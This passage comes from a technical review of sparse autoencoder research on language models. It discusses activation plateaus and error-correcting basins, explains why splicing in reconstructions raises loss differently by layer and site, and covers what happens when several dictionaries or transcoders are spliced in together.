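This equals 1 when p is 2, meaning no preference. It rises to 1.05 when p is 2.3 and 1.12 when p is 3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit. In that limit, each direction has its own independent threshold, and the mixture must be long enough for one of its two components to cross its threshold.

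When p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form vᵀAv, as the KL divergence does for short errors. If the features greatly outnumber the n dimensions of the space and are spread evenly over it, their average sensitivity is tr(A)/n, the same as for random directions. Some features can then be more sensitive than random directions only if others are less sensitive. This limit does not apply when p is greater than 2.

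| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: difference in mean activation between matched prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| 33 most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO: directions found by searching for the largest change at a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
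| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions come from 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Removing pairs that overlapped too much left 318. The exponent for these directions was also about 2.3 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It stayed above 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed later layers, added vectors instead of rotating, halved or doubled the threshold, or measured KL divergence. They tested SAE latents only in Gemma-2-9B, at layer 2, with one dictionary of about 16,000 latents.

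The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two features has to go only 5% further than a single feature to break the plateau. The effect may matter more when an error is spread over many features. If the same model holds for m equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, an even mixture breaks the plateau at m^(1/2 − 1/p) times the distance for one direction. For 100 directions, this factor is 1.35 at p = 2.3 and 2.15 at p = 3. These figures are extrapolations, because the experiment tested only pairs.

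Contrastive and SAE directions only approximate the model's features, so the measured exponent p could be too low. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from 2.4 to 2. They also ran the procedure on a small artificial network whose true features they knew. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs made of 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as it has neurons. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The exponents in language models could therefore come from features with a true exponent near 3. The artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so these results are better evidence for the method than for any particular exponent.

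A direction with an exponent above 2 isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also leave open other explanations for the plateaus, including general robustness learned in training and a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface on which real ones lie. The second explanation would not require fixed feature directions. Under either explanation, the commenter's argument from good behaviour does not directly predict these models' preference for single directions over mixtures.

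### Basins around natural activations

If later layers correct errors, they should treat an artificial activation differently from a natural one and gradually move it towards the natural ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They rotated each activation through a full circle and passed every point on the circle through one or more layers. They measured how much the layers lengthened each vector and how far the output moved per degree of rotation, which they call its speed.

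Natural activations grow moderately in length from one layer to the next, and the same layers lengthen points farther around the circle much more. At several layers the natural activation also sits on a small peak within this low-growth basin. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with three kinds of artificial ones:

- random directions scaled to natural lengths, which fall outside the basin
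- shuffled activations, which take each coordinate from a different natural activation
- Gaussian activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the natural mean and covariance

Shuffled and Gaussian activations fall inside the basin but mostly lack the peak. At many layers, their norms shrink. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the norm can shrink only if the output points partly against the activation, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. As these artificial activations pass through more layers, the growth rate of their norms approaches that of natural activations.

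The growth at a single layer was often enough to identify an artificial activation. At the best layer for each model, a randomly chosen natural activation outscored a randomly chosen Gaussian one with probability 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. The test worked less well near the ends of the models. At layer 31 of Llama, the probability was 0.555, close to chance (0.5).

Natural and artificial activations both lie in low-speed basins, and their speed profiles over a single layer are alike. They differ after several layers, when speed is measured along a circle through two activations. Two natural activations are separated by a barrier, a stretch of high speed where the layers pull neighbouring points apart, whereas two artificial activations generally share one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with a probability of 0.938 to 0.996.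 This agrees with the sharp jumps that Janiak and colleagues saw between dissimilar prompts. It also qualifies the first 2024 result, in which artificial activations had no plateau. Measured by speed over a layer or so, they do have one, but they lack a boundary that separates them from one another.

A steering experiment gives more direct evidence than these observations of shape that the basins affect predictions. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to Llama's activations on English text to make the next token Chinese. With a fixed strength tuned in advance, 8.2% of the model's top predictions on web text were still in a language other than Chinese. When they chose the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin, the figure fell to 6.6%. The best possible strength for each token gave 3.9%.

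In an earlier study, *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that recovery depends on the layer where activations are moved. They moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid in the plane of the two main directions of variation. Later activations returned fairly close to their normal path after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far from it after a move at layer 0. The result was worse still at layer 31. The poor recovery from layer 0 seems to contradict Shinkle and Heimersheim, who found that plateaus are sharper when more layers remain. But the experiment used a single prompt, and each move also erased everything in the activation outside the plane, which is far more than an SAE loses.

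### Activations built from latents

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of latents, so researchers can use its dictionary to build artificial activations and test whether the model responds to them as it does to real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues did this at the input to layer 1 of GPT-2 small, using Joseph Bloom's SAEs. Their simpler method replaces each active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, giving the replacement the same value. The more careful method also keeps the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others. These similarities matter because one latent dominates at this site, contributing about 49% of the total on average, and the other active latents tend to point slightly towards it.

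The first experiment pushed real activations towards various targets in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the distance at the last layer grew fastest.

| Target of the push | Mean step of steepest change | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 20.7 |
| Latents matched on frequency and cosine similarity | 43.5 | 21.7 |
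| Latents matched on frequency | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gaussian activation | 52.5 | 26.2 |

Reconstructions have almost the same effect as the real activations they approximate, and the more careful recipe comes close. All these directions subtract the starting activation, so the criticism of Heimersheim and Mendel's directions applies to the gap between real and Gaussian targets. It affects the comparison between a real activation and its reconstruction much less, because both directions subtract the same activation.

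Reconstructions nearly tied with real activations, but this comparison is a lenient test of an SAE. The targets were on average about 40 away from the starting points, so a reconstruction error of 10 at right angles to the push would change the push's direction by only 14°. The model would then receive much the same mixture of old and new activation at step 41. When the pushes covered a fixed fraction of the way to the target instead of a fixed length, reconstructions did slightly worse than real activations. The steepest change came 53% of the way to the target for reconstructions, 52% for real activations and 65% for Gaussian ones.

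The second experiment pushed the artificial activations in random directions and measured how far they could go before the distance at the last layer exceeded 20. Real activations could be pushed furthest. Those built by the careful recipe could be pushed no further than Gaussian ones, and those built by the simple recipe could be pushed the least. An arbitrary set of latents, even with realistic frequencies and values, therefore does not make an activation that can be perturbed with little effect on the later layers. Both recipes are missing something about which latents occur together, and how strongly.

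Giglemiani and colleagues also found plateaus around SAE reconstructions of real activations. The encoder reads an activation the model produced, so it picks latents that fit together, and the decoder evidently preserves enough of that arrangement for a plateau to remain. The researchers studied one early layer of one small model and did not quantify how the plateaus around reconstructions compare in size with those around the original activations.

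### How a plateau changes the effect of a splice

Reconstruction errors should barely increase the loss if they stay within the plateau of the original activation, while longer errors should increase it a lot. The loss increase then depends on how the errors' lengths vary between tokens, even when their directions are equally sensitive. For example, if every plateau ended at a distance of 20 and going past that distance raised the KL divergence by 2 nats, an SAE with errors of length 15 at every token would not raise the KL divergence. An SAE with errors of length 10 at 90% of tokens and about 37 at the other 10% would raise it by 0.2 nats on average, although both SAEs have an average squared error of about 225 and therefore the same FVU.

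Activation plateaus may partly explain why the KL divergence of Zeng and colleagues' ReLU SAE was out of proportion to its squared error. They would also fit Gurnee's finding that the harm varied widely from token to token. But errors in more sensitive directions could produce both results without plateaus.

A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original activation is at an angle of 18° to it, well within the 40° plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel measured. Splicing in reconstructions still raises the loss, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. A plateau experiment disturbs one token at an early layer, whereas a splice disturbs every token, and attention can combine errors from many of them. Splices at later layers also leave fewer MLPs to suppress the error. Finally, the 40° figure is for random directions, but an SAE's errors include omitted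 features, and leaving out features is particularly harmful according to Lindsey's result.

The exponent p also implies that an error spread thinly over many features should stay within the plateau for longer than an error of the same length concentrated on one or two. An SAE that gets many latent values slightly wrong would then do less harm than one that misses a single strong feature, at the same squared error. For the most active SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, the exponent of 2.28 suggests that the advantage of spreading the error is modest. The end-to-end SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested, with their long flat curves and sudden rise, would be an extreme case.

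Later layers may also restore information that the reconstruction has lost, in which case the loss increase understates how much was lost. But if an error moves the activation into another basin, later layers may amplify the error by processing the activation as if it came from a different text.

The averaged curves in Lee and Heimersheim's work don't show how often reconstruction errors pass the edge of a plateau. The curves for ordinary SAEs rise gradually, but averaging would give much the same shape if each token had a sharp edge at a different distance. A direct test would extend the reconstruction error separately at each token, find the length at which the output jumps, and compare it with the error's actual length. The share of tokens already past their jump would show how much of the loss increase comes from errors that the later layers did not absorb.

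## How the loss depends on the layer and the place of the splice

Equally accurate reconstructions can raise a language model's loss by very different amounts depending on where they are spliced in. A splice near the end of the network often raises the loss more than one near the start, and a splice in the residual stream should raise it more than one at an MLP or attention output. Some recent models do not follow these patterns. All the measurements here are for one dictionary spliced in at a time.

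### One contribution or the whole stream

A splice at an MLP or attention output leaves the other contributions to the residual stream intact, whereas a splice in the stream itself replaces everything the later layers receive with the dictionary's reconstruction.

Let a be the output of one component and m the stream just after the component has added it. An error e in a is also an error in m, and its relative size there is

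‖e‖ / ‖m‖ = ( ‖e‖ / ‖a‖ ) × ( ‖a‖ / ‖m‖ )

If an SAE reconstructs a component's output with an error 30% as long as that output, and the output is 10% as long as the residual stream, the splice changes the stream by only 3% of its length. An SAE on the stream itself with the same relative error would change it by 30%. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, so the splice at the component would cause about a hundredth as much divergence, provided the model is equally sensitive to the directions of both errors.

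Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give essentially this explanation for their Gemma 2 results in *Gemma Scope*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The cross-entropy increase was consistently higher for the residual stream than for the other two sites, although the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three.

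The fraction of loss recovered hides most of this difference, because the ablation gap shrinks along with the loss increase. Under mean ablation, with loss measured as KL divergence, the quadratic approximation gives

1 − R ≈ tr(GS) / tr(GΣ)

which is the sensitivity-weighted share of the variance that the dictionary loses. If the later layers respond a hundred times less to everything at one site, both traces shrink a hundredfold and R stays the same. Two SAEs can therefore both score 90% while one of them costs the model a hundred times as much loss. The formula is only a rough guide for the residual stream, because ablating the whole stream is far too large a change for a quadratic approximation.

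### What changes with depth

Activations in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw lengths can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they rescaled the activations to a common average squared length before training. Later layers usually rescale the stream before using it, so the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the stream's length. Raw squared errors at layers 5 and 20 are therefore not comparable.

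The content of the activation also changes with depth. Near the input, the residual stream holds little beyond the current token, so a dictionary can reconstruct it with a few latents. Dooms and Wilhelm found signs that SAE latents respond mostly to single tokens in early layers and more often to pairs of tokens in later ones. But this complexity grows slowly. When they recomputed GPT-2 small's activations from only the last few tokens of each text, three tokens were generally enough for an adequate approximation at every layer.

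When a splice introduces an error at an early layer, the MLPs in later layers can shrink the error if it is small, as the plateau experiments showed, or amplify it if it crosses a plateau's edge. An error introduced after the last layer passes only through the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix, so it changes each token's logit roughly in proportion to its inner product with that token's row of the matrix.

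At deeper layers, activations are harder to reconstruct and fewer layers remain to correct the error, but fewer also remain to amplify it. Finding where the loss increase peaks therefore requires measurement.

### Layer by layer

The loss increase grew steeply towards the output, both in the ordinary TopK SAEs that Zeng and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and in those that Dooms and Wilhelm trained on Pythia-1.4B. Dooms and Wilhelm trained theirs on only 70 million tokens for lack of compute, so some of the growth in Pythia may be because SAEs at deeper layers need longer training.

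*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives figures for the first seven layers of a language model, using a set of existing SAEs and a second set derived from them. The ablation gap in the fifth column is the cross-entropy increase divided by 1 − R.

| Layer | L0 | Increase, original SAE (nats) | Loss recovered, original SAE | Implied ablation gap (nats) | Increase, second SAE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
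| 0 | 13 | 0.021 | 99.9% | 14 to 42 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.019 | 99.6% | 5 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.066 | 98.6% | 5 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.162 | 98.4% | 10 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.124 | 99.1% | 14 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.141 | 98.9% | 13 | 0.093 |
| 6 | 52 | 0.142 | 98.6% | 10 | 0.101 |

The original SAEs score 98.6% at both layer 2 and layer 6, but splicing in their reconstructions increases the loss more than twice as much at layer 6. From layer 2 to layer 3, the loss increase becomes two and a half times as large while the score falls by 0.2 points, because the ablation gap doubles. At layer 0, the score is too close to 100% to estimate the gap accurately. Squared error doesn't predict the loss increase any better. At layer 1 it was about 190 times as large as at layer 0, but the loss increase was slightly smaller.

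For the original SAEs, the loss increase peaks at layer 3. For the second set, it climbs steadily from 0.011 to 0.101 nats. At layer 3, the second SAE's loss increase is 64% lower than the original's, but its squared error is only 4% lower. The peak therefore seems to come from the original layer 3 SAE, whose errors probably pointed in directions that raised the loss, rather than from the layer itself. A peak found with only one set of SAEs is weak evidence about the model. L0 also quadruples over these seven layers, so the rise would probably be steeper if the number of active latents were fixed.

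He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, an instruction-tuned model with 28 layers. Splices into the residual stream and the MLP outputs at layers 0 and 1 preserved most of the model's performance. Performance fell markedly for splices at layers 2 to 4, then gradually recovered from layer 5 to the last layer. The SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout the network, so the size of their reconstruction errors probably doesn't account for the drop.

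They suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily. The dip could also come from the first position. In many models, the norm of the activation there becomes unusually large within the first few layers, which could produce a dip at those layers if the splice includes that position. The measure may contribute too. He, Wang and colleagues describe it as "the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered". If that means the share of the loss increase from ablation that the reconstruction recovers, a smaller increase from ablation at layers 2 to 4 would lower the score even if the loss increase from the splice were unchanged.

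Lieberum and colleagues report that the trade-off between L0 and loss in Gemma 2 varies smoothly with depth at all three sites, with no layer standing out. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Splicing a residual-stream SAE with 128,000 latents into layer 15, about halfway through the model, raised the loss by 0.162 nats. The same SAE raised it by only 0.090 nats in the instruction-tuned version, tested on chat transcripts. He, Shu and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the task being more robust to errors, not to better reconstruction. This difference is as large as many differences between layers, so layer curves from different models and texts can't be compared directly.

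In that transfer test, SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned model everywhere except at the last layer (layer 31, just before the final rescaling), where the results were significantly worse. He, Shu and colleagues did not look into the cause. One explanation is that the activation at this point is already close to the prediction itself, and instruction tuning changes what the model predicts.

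The rise in later layers seen in Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B therefore does not hold across model families. The studies also differ in SAE type, L0 and amount of training, any of which could change how the loss varies by layer.

### Three rankings of the sites

The ranking of sites also differs between the released suites. Lieberum and colleagues found the highest loss increase in the residual stream. He, Shu and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than SAEs at other sites on L0, variance explained and loss increase. In Qwen3-1.7B, the residual stream and the MLP outputs both did better than the attention outputs.

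He, Shu and colleagues conjecture that many features are spread over the outputs of several layers. An SAE on one component's output receives only a small part of such a feature, which acts as noise in training. This could well make an MLP output harder to reconstruct with 50 active latents. It's less clear how it could make the loss increase larger, since the rest of the residual stream still bypasses the splice. An SAE at an MLP output should seldom increase the loss more than removing the MLP does, so the ablated loss at each site would show whether the ranking is plausible, but their three measures don't include it.

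Their variance explained also differs from the usual one, because it divides the squared error by the activation's squared length instead of its squared distance from the mean. A site where the activations share a large constant part therefore gets a high score for reproducing that constant. This may favour the residual stream, but it doesn't affect the loss figures.

"Attention output" refers to different sites in different suites. In Gemma Scope, the SAE reads the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final linear map. Gemma 2 then rescales the result to a standard length before adding it to the stream, so a reconstruction being 10% too short overall adds no loss. Llama and Qwen models don't rescale after attention, and He, Wang and colleagues took the activations after the linear map. They explain the poor results at this site by saying that attention outputs depend more on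 interactions between tokens, so errors in them do more damage downstream.

A transcoder introduces its error at the same place as an MLP SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than MLP SAEs with the same L0, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including Gemma 2's different MLP design, an SAE architecture that helps SAEs more than transcoders, and an error in one of the two implementations, but they did not test which was responsible.

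### L0 and dictionary width

More active latents lower the loss increase at every site, though variance explained may not reflect the improvement. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the loss. The extra latents must have carried little of the activation's variance but much of what the later layers use.

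The loss increase depends on more than L0. At layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, TopK SAEs with about 50 active latents matched or beat ReLU SAEs with about 150 on both variance explained and loss increase.

Wider dictionaries usually help too. In the residual stream, Lieberum and colleagues compared widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents at one middle layer of each model and found that wider SAEs reconstructed better at a given L0. They trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, which put the narrowest at a disadvantage beyond their size. He, Shu and colleagues also found a lower loss increase with 128,000 latents than with 32,000.

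The exception is again attention in Qwen3-1.7B, where SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0. At layer 2 the wider SAE also explained unusually little variance. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary breaks one stable feature into several narrower and less consistent ones. They trained both widths with the same hyperparameters, so the wider SAEs may instead have been harder to train with those settings.

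Newer suites of SAEs allow cleaner comparisons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes a wider range of dictionary sizes and L0 values at four depths in each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. For five of them, each layer has SAEs of the same width with L0 values of 50 and 100, so comparing them isolates the effect of L0. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP units. Their SAEs have either 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100, so any gain could come from the width or the L0.

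### A site that is fragile to noise

A high loss increase can also come from the site itself. At the attention output of GPT-2 small's layer 0, Logan Riggs found random vectors more harmful than his SAE's reconstructions. He also tested sites without a dictionary, adding random noise to the activations at one site at a time and keeping their length at about 0.9 of the original, close to that of his SAE's reconstructions. As the cosine similarity to the original activations fell, the loss rose far more steeply at layer 0's attention output than at other layers.

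The SAE's KL divergence at this site would look like a bad result at most others, but it was less than a fifth of the random vectors'. The SAE therefore avoided most of the harm that a random error of the same size does there. The experiment was informal, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

The formula for the relative error suggests why the attention output of layer 0 is a fragile place to splice. Before this output is added, the stream contains only the embedding, so the attention output may be a much larger part of the stream than at later layers. The same relative error in it would then cause a larger relative error in the stream. In GPT-2, the MLP of the same layer takes the stream with this error as input, so its output changes too. In the Pythia models, the MLP runs in parallel with attention and does not receive the error, so the site should be less fragile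 there if this explanation is right.

Before comparing dictionaries across layers or sites, an experimenter can measure each site's sensitivity by adding random errors of several norms to its activations and plotting the loss increase. Covariance-matched errors suit this better than isotropic ones. Riggs proposed marking each SAE's result on such a plot. A steep noise curve at layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B would mean that those layers are sensitive to error, while a flat curve with the SAEs' results far above it would mean that the dictionaries are the problem.

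## Splicing several dictionaries at once

Explaining how a language model arrives at an answer usually involves many layers, so it requires a dictionary at each of them. Splicing them all in at once usually raises the loss more than splicing in any one of them, but the combined increase can be smaller or larger than the sum of the separate increases. Its size depends on which activations the dictionaries receive and on whether they replace the whole residual stream or only the contributions of single components.

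### Two ways to splice a stack

In teacher-forced replacement, each dictionary encodes the clean activation, meaning the untouched model's activation at that site. The experimenter runs the untouched model once, stores its activations at all the chosen sites, and writes their reconstructions into a second run. In sequential replacement, each dictionary encodes the activation as altered by any earlier splices. With splices at layers 0, 6 and 12, for example, the layer 6 dictionary encodes an activation altered by the layer 0 splice, and the layer 12 dictionary encodes one altered by both earlier splices.

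Teacher forcing keeps one dictionary's errors out of the next dictionary's input, so it isolates the quality of the reconstructions. But it needs the original model's activations at every site, so only sequential replacement tests whether the model can run on the dictionaries alone.

A splice in the residual stream overwrites the whole vector. Under teacher forcing, if the splices cover every token, the last one erases the effects of all the earlier ones, so the loss of a stack of ordinary residual-stream SAEs is just the loss of its last SAE. A splice at an MLP output changes only one contribution to the stream, so the errors from every splice stay in it.

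### Why the losses need not add

Errors from splices at several MLP outputs combine the same way as errors at several tokens, so the loss increases add on average only if the errors are unrelated. If four MLP splices all cause the same change in the residual stream, the quadratic approximation gives 16 times the KL divergence of one splice, whereas adding the separate increases gives four times.

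In the residual stream, a repeated error can have the opposite effect. If the dictionaries at layers 6 and 12 both lack a latent for the topic of a passage, the first splice removes the topic from the stream. Unless the layers in between recompute it, the second splice has nothing left to remove, and the two together increase the loss no more than one does.

Later MLPs can absorb a small error before the next splice adds another, which keeps the combined loss down. But two errors that each stay within an activation plateau can cross its edge together, which raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder also removes the components that, according to Shinkle and Heimersheim, create the plateaus. A transcoder trained only on clean activations has seen no examples of how the MLP responds to disturbed ones, so it may not correct errors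 as the MLP does.

SAEs are trained on the unmodified model's activations, but in a sequential splice every SAE after the first receives activations already changed by earlier reconstructions. TopK SAEs are especially sensitive to this, because a latent just below the cutoff has a value of zero and jumps to roughly the cutoff value when it is selected. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting a single latent to zero in the first SAE changed which latents the second one selected in 74% to 89% of cases. A full splice usually changes the activation more than removing one latent does, so the second SAE in a sequential stack will often select different latents than it would on the clean activation.

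### ReSAE

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the fact that much of a late activation is carried over from earlier layers. SAEs trained separately at several layers all spend latents on this shared part. A Residualized Sparse Autoencoder (ReSAE) leaves it out. For two chosen layers with activations h₁ and h₂, Poduval and colleagues fit a matrix A and a vector c that predict h₂ from h₁, and train the second SAE only on what the prediction misses:

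ρ₂ = h₂ − (A h₁ + c)

With ρ̂₂ as that SAE's output, the reconstruction of the full activation is

ĥ₂ = A ĥ₁ + c + ρ̂₂

and a third layer builds on ĥ₂ in the same way. In a sequential splice, the second SAE reads the activation that arrives at its layer minus A ĥ₁ + c. If the first splice made an error e₁, the arriving activation shifts by roughly A e₁ and the prediction shifts by exactly A e₁. Most of the shift therefore cancels, and the SAE's input stays close to what it saw in training. The error itself doesn't go away, because A e₁ remains in ĥ₂.

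They trained both kinds of SAE on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 latents per layer and an average of k = 40, 80, 160 or 320 active. At every k, the ordinary SAEs explained more of the activations' variance (0.823 to 0.902, against 0.780 to 0.864 for the ReSAEs), but the ReSAEs had lower loss under teacher forcing. The ReSAEs' lowest loss was 2.398 nats, at k = 320, which is 0.138 above the untouched model's 2.260.

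Both ordinary SAEs and ReSAEs did worse under sequential replacement. The ordinary SAEs had lower loss when k was very small, but the ReSAEs had lower loss at k = 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues think that a ReSAE with few latents can't encode enough of ρ, and that nothing later in the chain restores what it missed.

To test whether single-layer results predict the combined one, they define the overinteraction of a set of layers S. If Δ(S) is the cross-entropy increase from splicing at all the layers in S sequentially, and Δ(ℓ) the increase from splicing at layer ℓ alone, then

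OI(S) = Δ(S) − Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over the layers ℓ in S

An overinteraction of zero means that the loss increases from separate splices add up to the increase from splicing all the dictionaries at once. The ordinary SAEs had a large negative overinteraction, especially at small k, so the four splices together raised the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate increases. This would be expected if the dictionaries lose the same information at every layer. The ReSAEs' overinteraction was much closer to zero at k = 80 and above.

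Poduval and colleagues count an overinteraction near zero as an advantage because it makes the combined effect predictable, though that effect can still be large. If four splices each raise the loss by 0.3 nats alone and together raise it by 0.7, their overinteraction is −0.5. If four others each raise it by 0.2 alone and together raise it by 0.8, their overinteraction is zero, but they damage the model more. At k = 80 the ReSAEs composed more additively but did not yet beat the ordinary SAEs on sequential loss.

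In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they fixed k at 160 and spliced at four, five or seven layers between 2 and 26.

| Gemma-2-9B, k = 160 | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential loss increase (nats) | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |
| Teacher-forced loss increase (nats) | higher at every spacing | 0.026 to 0.058 |

The ReSAEs roughly halved the sequential increase, but even their smallest sequential increase was more than 12 times their largest teacher-forced one. Nearly all of the sequential increase therefore came from errors that passed through several dictionaries and the layers between them.

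The most interesting result is that the ReSAEs have lower loss despite explaining less variance. Poduval and colleagues take this as evidence that ReSAEs use their latents for directions that the next layers use. But their comparison gives the ReSAEs an advantage. At layer 18 of Pythia, the ordinary SAE's reconstruction uses about 320 latents, while the ReSAE's also uses the latents of the three earlier dictionaries, about 1,280 in all. Comparing a ReSAE with k = 80 to an ordinary SAE with k = 320 would equalise the totals at that layer. Since only the last reconstruction matters under teacher forcing, the fair comparison of explained variance is also at layer 18, and an average over the four layers could hide a different ranking there.

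The ReSAEs' latents also did better on some tests that didn't involve splicing. Their directions duplicated one another less, and a classifier using five latents was more accurate at k = 40 (0.879 versus 0.849). But the latents usually did worse on a test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming it.

### Replacing every MLP

Most attempts to run a language model on dictionaries replace the MLPs and leave attention alone. The best-known attempt is that of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

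ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(j→ℓ) f(j), summed over the layers j ≤ ℓ

where f(j) holds the latent values at layer j and D(j→ℓ) is the decoder from layer j to layer ℓ. Putting these outputs in place of all the MLPs gives what they call the replacement model. It runs sequentially, so the transcoder has to work on activations it never saw in training.

In an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and 88 active latents per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the tested tokens. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to leave out the easy ones. The share could be quite different on ordinary text, where easy tokens should raise it and tokens that the original gets wrong may lower it.

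Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report losses in nats after replacing every MLP, though in a model with only four layers and 67 million parameters, whose own loss is 2.71 nats. They trained transcoders for individual layers to preserve the model's output in three ways: all four together on clean inputs, all four together in sequence, and one at a time with the rest of the model intact. They compared these with their own method, VPD, which splits the weight matrices into simple pieces and keeps only those needed for each token.

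| Method | Loss increase on clean inputs | Loss increase in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained in sequence | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders worked well only in the mode they were trained for, whereas four good approximations of the MLPs should give similar results in both modes. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the later transcoders had learned to compensate for the earlier ones' errors, so together they preserved the output without each one copying its MLP. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

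The transcoders trained one at a time could not learn this. Splicing them in individually raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average, and splicing them in together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer figures is 0.52 to 0.76, so if the ends of the two ranges match, the joint increase exceeds the sum of the single-layer increases by about 0.04 to 0.23 nats. For Poduval and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, the joint increase was smaller than the sum. One would expect this difference if errors accumulate at MLP outputs but overwrite one another in the residual stream. The comparison is loose because the models and the training objectives differ.

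These increases are large in terms of training compute. The best sequential transcoder stack has about the same loss as the original model had after 8% of its training, which was 3.02 nats.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also found in a larger model that better reconstruction does not always give a better replacement. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. The whole replacement model had a lower KL divergence than one built from transcoders, although its FVU was much higher. The same was true of the other models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, the linear maps were trained partly to minimise KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage over transcoders trained only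 to reconstruct. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same short training.

Results from image models suggest that the number of spliced tokens matters as much as the number of spliced layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) replaces all 12 MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing them only at the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, left accuracy on one dataset at 61.3% to 61.7%, against 61.65% originally. Replacing them at every token clearly lowered accuracy. When only the class token was spliced, attention could still bring it clean information from the other tokens at each layer, which splicing every token prevents.

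### Error terms

Because a full replacement does so much damage, researchers who trace a computation through many layers usually put the missing part back. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they write each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

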